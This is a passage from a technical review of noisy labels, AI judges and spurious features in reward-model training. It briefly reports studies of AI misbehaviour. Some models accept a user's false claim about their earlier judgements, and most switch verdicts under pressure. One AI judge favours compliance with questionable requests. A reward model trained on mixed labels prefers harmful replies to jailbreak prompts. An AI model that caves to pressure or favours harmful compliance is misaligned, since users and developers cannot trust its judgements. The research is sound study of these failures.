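Human comparisons are expensive, and Lambert notes that many new projects use AI feedback instead. UltraFeedback is one of the most popular sources. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It separately wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score. The developers of Zephyr, an open chatbot, used these overall scores to choose the preferred response.

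Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found scoring errors in a preference dataset of roughly 64,000 prompts by sorting the preferred responses by score and reading the ones at the top. Some had the maximum score of 10 but a harshly negative critique. Argilla reported the bug and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. It then ignored the critique scores and ranked responses by the average of the four other ratings, which changed the preferred response in about half of all cases.

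Wu attributes that entire change to the bug, but 2,000 bad examples are far too few to account for it. Most of the change must come from replacing one measure of quality with another. GPT-4's overall scores and its average ratings often favoured different responses, even in examples with no known error. Many of these disagreements were probably between responses of similar quality, since *When Data is the Algorithm* notes that GPT-4 frequently gave both responses in a pair the same score.

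In December 2023, Argilla released Notus, a chatbot trained on the new preferences with Zephyr's recipe. It scored 91.4% on the AlpacaEval benchmark against Zephyr's 90.6%, and 7.30 on MT-Bench against 7.34. Changing half of the preferred responses barely affected the results, either because most of the changes involved responses of nearly equal quality or because the benchmarks could not detect the difference.

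AI judges also have systematic biases. Jha asked three open models to judge MultiPref pairs in both orders. When he swapped the responses, the models reversed their preference on 45%, 25% and 24% of pairs. For one model, he also changed the required output from a structured format to a single digit. It then gave the same judgement on only 47% of pairs, with 146 judgements moving from A to B and three from B to A. Order affects newer judges too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 was consistent across the two orders in only 72–76% of its judgements of significance and clarity.

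Showing each pair in both orders exposes a preference for one position, but other biases remain. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at pairs where human annotators disagreed about whether a response that complied with a questionable request was better than one that refused. An AI judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant.

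*Helpful or Safe?* found a similar trade-off in UltraFeedback's labels. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73% and 75% of 500 random pairs, but a model trained to score safety agreed on only 45%, worse than chance. Labels can therefore reflect helpfulness reasonably well but safety poorly.

AI judges often agree with each other more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave the same answer in 82% of comparisons, while two people did so in 44%. In *TaP* (2025), AI labellers agreed more than 90% of the time and people nearly 80%. High agreement is only reassuring if the judges make independent mistakes. Models that share a preference for compliance or a certain format make correlated mistakes, and averaging their votes would preserve the shared bias.

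Disagreement with people doesn't prove that an AI judge is wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the half of the studies where people agreed most, their agreement with each other was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had between 0.47 and 0.64 agreement with people. In the other half, people's agreement with each other was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people was 0.29 to 0.44. Those studies classified texts rather than comparing responses, but low human agreement would limit an AI judge's score on comparisons in the same way.

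Replacing people with AI judges does not avoid the problem in Wu's swap experiment either. He calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected him, and the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of trials. When he told models that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

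### Whether disagreement is noise

Developers who treat disagreement as noise combine the labels for each pair by majority vote or averaging, and some discard the pairs on which annotators differ most. These methods make sense if there is a right answer and people sometimes miss it. The retest results support part of that view, since annotators who contradict themselves add at least some noise.

*When Data is the Algorithm* describes an experiment that removed the pairs whose labels conflicted with an independent reward model's scores. Both Llama and Qwen models did better on almost all benchmarks when trained with DPO on the remaining pairs. This is some evidence that the removed labels were errors, but scores on a benchmark that rewards majority tastes would also improve if the filter had removed legitimate minority preferences.

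Averaging can also cancel out differences between annotators. Jha compared MultiPref's crowd workers with its experts on pairs where each group's two annotators agreed. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, yet they ranked the dataset's six language models identically. Jha warns that this may not hold for longer rankings. He calculated an 86% chance that switching groups would change the order of ten similarly spread models. He also suspects that reward models are more vulnerable than rankings because they learn from individual labels, but he did not test this.

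Random mistakes could produce the 9.2%, although it looks like a difference in values or expertise. If every annotator picked the wrong response 18% of the time, then among pairs where two groups of two were each unanimous, the groups would choose opposite winners about 9% of the time, ignoring ties.

Zhang and colleagues make the best-known case against treating disagreement as noise. They examined MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had strong preferences on both sides. Near-ties can't easily explain these cases, because people who see little difference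 between two answers should not strongly prefer one.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one, and these were among the most common:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
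| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. In one example, the prompt told the assistant to pretend to be a database server. In the first response, the assistant introduced itself as a server and described its strengths. In the second, it displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions. Both are reasonable ways to interpret the request.

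The table is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the annotators for their reasons. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so that difference may not have caused the disagreement. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another when classifying the causes. The "errors" row counts faults in the responses, such as invented facts, not annotators' mistakes.

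A stronger argument is that disagreement is partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number. The best of these models scored 0.65 at identifying HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5. If disagreement came only from random slips, a model could not predict it from the text. But mistakes would also be predictable if annotators made more of them on difficult texts, so the result rules out symmetric noise as the only cause, but not instance-dependent noise.

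The same experiments offer some weak support for averaging. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on majority votes predicted individual annotators' choices slightly better than those trained on every separate label (66.3% against 64.8% on MultiPref, and 68.3% against 67.8% on HelpSteer2). But models trained on HelpSteer2 to predict each response's helpfulness score did slightly better with every separate label (67.5% against 66.9%). Majority voting also discards the information that people were divided, and it may affect some groups more than others. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which voting under-represented particular social groups. Xu and colleagues want legitimate disagreement to stay in preference data, and compare this to a court that issues a binding majority ruling and also publishes the dissenting opinions.

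*NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to separate errors from real disagreement. If the members of a group consistently differ from everyone else, its statistical model treats the difference as real disagreement, but it discounts labels that fit no such pattern. On synthetic data with known answers, the model recovered those answers better than traditional ways of combining labels. However, it depends on differences following group lines, and a preference for short answers may be unrelated to background.

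Ghafouri and colleagues object to both sides' assumption that a label always reflects some preference. Surveys since the 1960s have shown that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many give a different answer months later. Annotators who must rate a routine greeting may be doing the same, in which case their labels are neither failed attempts at the right answer nor minority views worth preserving.

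Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing datasets. For 18.6% of prompts, this changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful. Average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions, whereas purely random answers would have pulled ratings predictably towards the middle. Removing people also changes whose values the dataset represents, so the new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

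## What the training loss does with noisy labels

A reward model trained with cross-entropy learns how often each label appears in its training data. When some labels are wrong, the proportions it learns include the mistakes, because the loss is computed the same way for a mistake as for a sincere judgement.

The derivations below assume a perfectly fitted model, with unlimited data and a network that can give any text any score. Real models fall short of this, but the assumption isolates the distortion caused by the labels, which more data would not remove.

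### Random flips

Suppose careful judges would prefer a response with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is its true reward margin over the alternative. With σ(Δ) in place of p, the earlier formula for labels that flip with probability ε becomes

P(recorded as winner) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

The loss is lowest when the model's probability that a response is preferred equals the probability that the noisy labels mark it as preferred, so the learned margin is the log-odds of that noisy-label probability. With a noise rate of ε, this probability stays between ε and 1 − ε, which limits the learned margin to log((1 − ε)/ε). At a noise rate of 0.25, the limit is log 3, or about 1.10, however much better one response is.

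| True margin | Learned, ε = 0.1 | Learned, ε = 0.25 | Learned, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Limit | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

Label noise preserves the order within each pair as long as ε is below 0.5, because the recorded probability is above one half exactly when σ(Δ) is. But it shrinks the margins unevenly. Very small margins are multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so they halve at ε = 0.25, and large ones shrink much more. If all margins halved, a developer could compensate by halving β, the strength of the KL penalty, since the optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by β. No choice of β would undo the uneven shrinkage, which at ε = 0.25 reduces the difference between margins of 4 and 8 from 4 to about 0.05.

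The same formula applies to classifiers of single texts, where the limit can be useful. If 1% of labels flip at random, raising the true probability of a positive label from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.6 to a log-odds reward, compared with 2.3 when the labels are clean.

### Scores that no longer add up

If text A's true reward is 2 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's, then A's is 4 higher than C's. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the labels imply margins of 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C, and 1.05 for A over C. The first two margins add up to 1.60, so no single set of scores fits all three, and the learned rewards depend on which pairs the annotators compared.

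| Pairs compared | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| B–C and A–C | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| All three equally often | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

The last row is a compromise, determined by a condition given in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). When the loss is lowest, each text's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals the average in the data. A wins 69% of its recorded comparisons with B and 74% of those with C. The fitted model predicts 65% and 78%, which have the same average but are both wrong.

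Label noise can even reverse the order of two texts that annotators never compared directly. Suppose a fourth text, D, has a true score 5 higher than C's, and annotators compare it only with C. Its learned margin over C is 1.08. If they compare A only with B, and B with C, then A's learned margin over C is 1.60. A therefore scores higher than D, although D's true score is 1 higher than A's. Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so their texts rarely form such chains, but similar conflicts can arise between pairs with similar wording because the network scores all pairs with the same weights.

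Some noise leaves the scores consistent. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses two kinds of noise. Its "ε-mislabeled" data has the random flips described above. In its "ω-uncertain" data, annotators choose the better response with probability σ(Δ/ω), so a larger ω brings every choice closer to a coin flip. With unlimited data, the learned margin is exactly Δ/ω. At ω = 2, margins of 2, 2 and 4 become 1, 1 and 2, so the first two still add up to the third, and halving β would undo the change.

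The two kinds of noise differ most on easy pairs. At a true margin of 10, an uncertain annotator with ω = 2 picks the worse response less than 1% of the time, but random flips at ε = 0.25 put the worse response first in a quarter of the labels. Mistakes on easy pairs therefore distort the scale of the rewards more than uncertainty over close ones does.

### Flips that depend on the class or the text

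Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a general formula that covers unequal flip rates. If careful judges would call a text positive with probability p, the recorded label is positive with probability

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p),

where a is the chance that a positive label flips and b the chance that a negative one does. Both can vary from text to text.

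Suppose the noise is class-conditional, with annotators recording 5% of positive judgements as negative and 25% of negative ones as positive. The probability that a text is recorded as positive is then 0.95p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.70p, which reaches 0.5 when p is about 0.36. A text that nearly two thirds of careful judges would call negative therefore gets a reward of 0.

| Text | True probability of positive | Reward from clean labels | Reward from noisy labels |
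|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was wonderful" | 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.38 |
| "The soup came with bread" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.41 |
| "The soup was cold" | 0.05 | −2.94 | −0.92 |

The order is still correct because the recorded probability rises steadily with p. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the moved zero point is harmless there. It matters if a developer uses zero as a cut-off, for example to discard negative texts. The uneven shrinkage is the larger problem for any method that depends on the sizes of rewards. Cold soup and wonderful soup were originally equally far from neutral, but cold soup is now 1.33 below it and wonderful soup is 1.97 above it.

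In pairwise data, the same rates could describe annotators who favour the left-hand response. They record 25% of preferences for the right-hand response as preferences for the left-hand one, and make the opposite error 5% of the time. If the interface shuffles the responses, the noise becomes symmetric, at the average rate of 15%. If the interface always puts a new model's response on the left, that response wins 60% of comparisons between equally good responses, and the reward model can then learn a margin of 0.41 in favour of the new model's style.

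Noise that depends on the text can change how texts rank as well as the gaps between their scores. Suppose 90% of careful judges would call "It was not the worst meal of my life, and I have been back twice" positive, but hurried annotators misread the understatement and flip 30% of its labels. The probability that its recorded label is positive is then 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. For "The soup was fairly good", with a true probability of 0.8 and a flip rate of 5%, it is 0.77, so this text ranks higher even though fewer careful judges would call it positive.

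Menon and colleagues proved that if both labels flip at the same rate for a given text, and that rate is always below 50%, every text's probability of a positive label stays on the correct side of 0.5. They also proved that the noise preserves the ranking of texts by this probability if flips are most common where careful judges are most divided and become rarer as the judges approach agreement. When positive and negative labels flip at different rates, preserving the ranking requires a further restriction on the difference between the rates.

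The simulation in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* preserves order because it flips labels most often where the preference is weak. The model in *When Human Preferences Flip* may not preserve order, because its flip rate also depends on length and wording. Two pairs with equally clear preferences can therefore have different noise rates, which lead to different learned margins.

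No such guarantee exists when the flip rate can depend freely on both the text and its true label. Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that any method trained only on noisy labels can, in the worst case, make errors in proportion to the average noise rate. Ordinary training already achieves the best possible worst-case bound, so improving on it requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

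### Neutral text

When annotators must label neutral text as positive or negative, their choices are arbitrary and may depend on the subject of the passage. The reward is then the log-odds of those choices. Suppose annotators label neutral passages about weddings positive 70% of the time and neutral passages about hospitals positive 30% of the time. The rewards are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, a gap of 1.69 between texts that express no sentiment. That is as large as the gap between an evenly balanced text and one that 84% of judges call positive. A generator steered by this reward would drift towards writing about weddings.

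More labels would only make the estimates of 70% and 30% more precise. A better network might increase the error, because a network must be able to tell weddings from hospitals to reproduce the annotators' habit. If the two subjects were equally common, a network that could not tell them apart would fit an even split and correctly learn a reward of 0.

The dataset would look exactly the same if wedding passages really were mildly positive and 70% of careful judges said so, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the labels alone. Pairwise data has the same problem when annotators must choose between two neutral passages. If they picked the wedding passage over the hospital passage 84% of the time, the learned margin would again be about 1.69.

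### Disagreement with a hidden cause

Even without flipped or forced labels, a reward model can misrepresent annotators who all record their preferences accurately. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model combines preferences across hidden contexts by Borda count.

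Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. For a reward model, this means ranking responses by their average chance of being preferred to the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, annotators who compare every pair equally often, and a reward function that can assign any value to each response.

The proof uses the condition that predicted and recorded average win rates match. Suppose response A has a higher average win rate than B, but the model gives it a lower reward. The model would then predict that A does worse than B against every other response, and so has a lower average win rate. That contradicts the recorded win rates, so A must have the higher reward.

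The result matters because a win counts the same however much the annotator cares about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth +20. The average value of mentioning the grant is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so users as a whole benefit.

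The comparisons record only that 80% prefer the answer without the grant. The reward model scores that answer higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, whether the information was worth 2 or 2,000 to the minority. The majority's mild preference therefore outweighs the minority's strong one, even though every label is accurate.

With more than two responses, the majority can lose as well. This example comes from the paper's proofs:

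| Response | Value to users | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 57% |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 60% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 33% |

A has the highest average value, and 60% of users prefer it to B, and 60% prefer it to C. However, 90% prefer B to C, which raises B's average win rate above A's (the averages include a draw of each response with itself). Fitting the rewards puts B ahead of A by 0.15, so the model predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, although A wins 60% of the time in the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning methods for collective decisions, points out that Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

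Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equaled its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the annotators valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average value still equaled its number. Option 0.9 wins half its comparisons, no more than option 0.4 does, so its Borda count is no higher. The learned rewards closely matched the Borda counts and differed from the average values, as the theorem predicts.

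They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, whose annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Because the prompts in the two parts differ enough for a model to infer which standard applies, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful help.

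| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model preferred the harmful response in a quarter of cases, which was not the aim of either set of instructions. The relabelling made the conflict stronger than it is in the original dataset. GPT-3.5's labels also matched the original labels only 63% of the time when it used the same standard, so ordinary label noise may have contributed.

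Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda count ranks responses by average value if disagreement follows the same pattern for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. When some responses are more divisive than others, the result can differ from a ranking by average value. But average value may not be the right goal, because it gives people with extreme preferences great influence, which the researchers say could be dangerous. Borda count limits that influence, but it can also reward annotators for misreporting their preferences.

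Comparisons do not contain enough information to recover the average value users place on a response. Suppose half of users value a response at 3, half value it at −1, and all value the alternative at 0. The response is better on average but wins only half its comparisons. If the values are instead 1 and −3, the response is worse on average but still wins half, so no training method can distinguish the two cases from choices alone.

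The voting analogy has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast number of responses and changes as developers collect new data. Annotators compare only a tiny, uneven sample of the possible pairs, so a real reward model does not compute an exact Borda count.

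The number of texts annotators choose from can also change what the policy learns. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) simulated a population in which 60% prefer concise explanations and 40% verbose ones, with no preference among explanations of the same kind. The trained policy always wrote concisely, as the majority wanted, when annotators chose between two texts, but it consistently wrote verbosely when they chose from a longer list.

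Xu and colleagues trace this to the extended Bradley–Terry model's assumption that adding an option to the list never changes the relative popularity of the others. Near-duplicates violate this assumption by splitting the vote. If a list has three concise texts and one verbose one, each concise text gets 20% of the choices and the verbose one gets 40%. The verbose text then earns a reward 0.69 higher than each concise one, although most people like it less. They add that the problem is not pronounced when people compare pairs, which is the usual procedure.

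### Limited data and memorisation

With limited data, the model often sees only one label for each pair. How it groups similar pairs determines whether it learns the overall noise rate or the individual mistakes.

Suppose the model gives the better response a margin of 3 in many similar pairs. A correct label pushes the margin up with a gradient of 1 − σ(3), or about 0.05, while a wrong label pushes it down with a gradient of 0.95, about 20 times as large. If 5% of the labels are wrong, there are 19 correct labels for every wrong one, and their effects balance at a margin of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, the limit derived earlier for symmetric noise.

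The balance lasts only while the network gives the pairs the same margin. If a mislabelled pair contains some incidental detail that sets it apart, such as a misspelt name, the network can lower the loss by memorising the wrong label and giving that pair its own margin in the wrong direction. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the loss itself doesn't limit the margin.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, connect memorisation to noise rates that vary between texts. They show that the expected loss on noisy labels equals the loss on clean labels plus

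(flip rate) × (loss on the wrong label − loss on the correct label).

Pan and colleagues argue that the wrong label dominates training where the flip rate is high, which forces the model to memorise it. The equation is sound, but it averages over all the labels a text might have received, so it describes a bias and gives little evidence about whether the model memorises one particular label. With cross-entropy, the wrong label's push on the model outweighs the correct label's only when the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds one minus the flip rate. This again limits the margin the model learns. To correct the loss, Pan and colleagues estimate each text's flip rate with the help of a few clean labels.

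A simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly that too much flexibility can hurt. The researchers trained networks of many sizes, from 64 parameters to about 20 million, on 16,384 comparisons. The labels came from the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one, so some favoured the worse option by chance. As the networks grew, they chose better options up to a point, then worse ones. The researchers attribute the decline to errors from the limited sample, though they did not check whether the networks had memorised specific labels. A broad range of sizes did nearly as well as the best.

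### How much noise a model can tolerate

A model can stay accurate with a surprising number of wrong labels if the classes are easy to separate. Menon and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten sixes from sevens, and flipped labels most often for the digits closest to the boundary between the two. They measured accuracy on clean labels:

| Training labels flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|
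| 16% | 98.7% |
| 30% | 94.5% |
| 39% | 82.6% |
| 45% | 68.7% |

Im and Li's theory explains this pattern for preference data with randomly flipped labels. It covers DPO and related methods early in training, before the loss has fallen far from its starting value. Each prompt has two possible responses, and the prompt's cluster determines which one is preferred. The network represents prompts as points on a high-dimensional sphere, with each cluster grouped around its own centre.

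The first training steps move the model along the line between the averages of the prompts under each label. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies this line's length by 1 − 2ε but, on average, doesn't change its direction. Chance variation in the sample changes the direction by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The model therefore needs at least on the order of 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²) examples, where γ measures how tightly the prompts cluster. That is 4 times as many as with clean labels at ε = 0.25, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45.

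According to the theorem, with enough examples, error stays close to zero until the noise rate nears 0.5. Its formal conditions require the cluster centres to be more than 157° apart and tie this angle to the size of the dataset. Both conditions can hold only with more than 26 billion examples, while HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how noise, separation and sample size trade off, but its guarantee does not cover existing datasets.

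Im and Li fine-tuned Llama models on short statements that test for particular attitudes, flipping up to half of the labels. Accuracy stayed high with more flipped labels for statements about "willingness to make acausal trades" (bargains between parties who cannot communicate) than for those about "desire to remove safety precautions". The model's internal representations of positive and negative examples were about 3.6 times as far apart for the first attitude. An instruction-tuned model separated the examples most and tolerated the most noise, while a smaller model tolerated the least.

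These tasks are much simpler than comparing two long answers, and accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward. A model can therefore do well on this test even if noise has shrunk its margins. Im and Li also expect their theorem to hold when flip rates differ between examples, with the average rate in place of ε. That seems safe only if the flips are unrelated to the content. If all the flipped labels are on sarcastic reviews, the flips change the direction of the line between the averages as well as shortening it.

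Luo and colleagues studied comparisons between responses of nearly equal quality, rather than flipped labels. They measured regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward ranks highest. They mainly assume that the best response to most prompts clearly beats the others. A parameter α describes how clear these preferences are, from 0, which assumes nothing about the gap between the best response and the rest, to 1, which means the gap is consistently wide. Their bound on regret is proportional to the power 1/(3 − 2α) of the learned reward's squared error.

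Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 at α = 0, 0.03 at α = 0.5 and 0.001 as α approaches 1. Clear preferences help because small errors in the rewards rarely change which response comes first. The theory also assumes a fixed set of responses, a smooth and bounded true reward, a correct model of how people choose, and enough comparisons to link every response to the others.

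The bounds weaken quickly as the input gets more complex. For an input of ten numbers and a moderately smooth reward, halving the bound takes about 128 times as much data with the clearest preferences and two million times as much without them. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so the theory can indicate why clear preferences help, but not how many comparisons a developer needs.

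Luo and colleagues also simulated unclear preferences. In 10% to 80% of the training pairs, they replaced the probability that the better option wins with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. As they altered more pairs, regret on clean test data rose and varied more between runs. They conclude that developers may need to filter out ambiguous examples.

The simulation is closer to random mislabelling than to natural ambiguity, because it turned clear preferences into near coin flips. Altering a share m of the pairs changes the average win probability from p to m/2 + (1 − m)p, the same as symmetric noise with ε = m/2. Altering 80% of the pairs is therefore like flipping 40% of the labels. With unlimited data, such noise would leave the better option ahead in every pair, so the extra regret must come from the limited sample. The case for filtering naturally ambiguous pairs is weaker, because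 choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses adds almost no regret.

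## Which features the reward model learns instead

A popular sentiment classifier from Hugging Face, a version of the small language model DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, classifies 91.3% of SST-2's development sentences correctly. Its documentation, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, reports that it gives "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but only 0.08 if the country is Afghanistan, although both sentences are neutral. If the log-odds are used as the reward, the sentences receive 2.09 and −2.44, a gap of about 4.5.

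The country name is a spurious feature, a property of text that affects the score but is not what people value. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) and its commenters found more spurious features in the same classifier. It scored a suggestion of Polish food as 98.7% negative, a suggestion of Indian food as 86.3% positive, and "Let's go eat babies" as 97.2% positive.

The shortage of neutral sentences in SST-2 is at least as likely an explanation as wrong labels, since the crowd workers who relabelled the development set almost never reversed a label. Associations from pretraining are another possible explanation, because DistilBERT was trained on a large amount of general text before any film reviews, and much of what people write about Afghanistan is about war.

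Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that such associations can survive reward training. They compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. They used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". The language models already differed in the same way before reward training.

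The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. On a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a third model family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Because the preference labels were the same, they can't have caused these differences. The tests used one-word answers and mainly two groups of values, so they don't measure how much pretraining affects the score of a full response.

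Label noise could help pretrained associations persist in the reward model. In Im and Li's theory, flipping a quarter of the labels quadruples the number of examples needed. If that held here, 100,000 noisy comparisons would correct the original model's associations about as well as 25,000 clean ones, but Christian and colleagues did not test this.

### How a spurious feature gains weight

Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, accuracy and length. In every training pair, one answer is more accurate and one, possibly the same one, is longer. Careful judges ignore length and pick the more accurate answer 80% of the time. The model adds a to the more accurate answer's score and l to the longer answer's score, so the more accurate answer's margin is a + l if it is also longer and a − l if it is shorter.

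If hurried judges supply 20% of the labels and pick the longer answer 80% of the time, an accurate answer that is also longer still wins 80% of its comparisons. An accurate answer that is shorter wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The best-fit weights on accuracy (a) and length (l) satisfy a + l = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and a − l = log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, which gives a = 1.07 and l = 0.32.

| Labels | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
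|---|---|---|
| All from careful judges | 1.39 | 0 |
| 20% flipped at random | 0.75 | 0 |
| 20% from hurried judges | 1.07 | 0.32 |
| 40% flipped at random | 0.24 | 0 |
| 40% from hurried judges | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With unlimited data, random label flips reduce the weight the reward model puts on accuracy without adding any to length. Hurried judges reduce the accuracy weight less, but they teach the model to reward length.

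With limited data, random flips also make spurious features more important relative to accuracy. Suppose the accurate answer is the longer one in half of 400 pairs. With clean labels, chance gives length a weight of around 0.13 in either direction, or 9% of the weight on accuracy. With 40% of labels flipped, the typical chance weight is 0.10, which is 42% of the remaining weight on accuracy. A neural network can draw on thousands of features, so some will match the flipped labels quite well by chance.

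Accurate labels can also teach the wrong feature if the network can't detect the right one. Suppose every judge is careful and chooses the accurate answer 80% of the time, but the network can't check facts. If the accurate answer is longer in 75% of pairs, the longer answer wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time, and the model learns a reward of 0.62 for length.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) describes two ways DPO can learn to rely on a spurious feature, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of features. Preferred responses may have more of the feature on average than rejected ones. Differences in the feature may also correlate with differences in real quality, so the feature helps predict which response is preferred. Both depend on the kinds of pairs in the dataset, so collecting more pairs of the same kinds doesn't remove the problem.

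Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) write in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that their theorems and experiments suggest DPO and RLHF make models give weight to every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with unlimited data and no wrong preferences. But if a model can measure accuracy exactly and the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then with unlimited data it gives length no weight, however often accurate answers are longer. Neither condition holds in practice, so the warning is still reasonable.

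Pairs of equally good answers can counteract a spurious feature such as length. Suppose a model scores the longer of two equally good answers higher by a margin m, and annotators choose each answer half the time. By Moya and colleagues' formula, these labels push the margin towards zero with an average strength of ½ tanh(m/2), which is 0.38 at a margin of 2 and 0 at a margin of 0. Random labels on equally good answers are therefore useful. If annotators pick the longer answer instead, the model learns from the same pairs to reward length.

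Researchers can also plant a spurious feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested a reward model designed to ignore such cues by adding a flattering opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses in HH-RLHF and 20% of the rejected ones, without changing any labels. If the phrases were placed independently, then when only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the preferred one 94% of the time. A reward model that used only this feature would learn a reward of 2.77 for flattery.

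### Noise and irrelevant features in robot tasks

To test how noise and spurious features interact, researchers need to know the true reward, which is rarely possible with text. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used simulated robots instead. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

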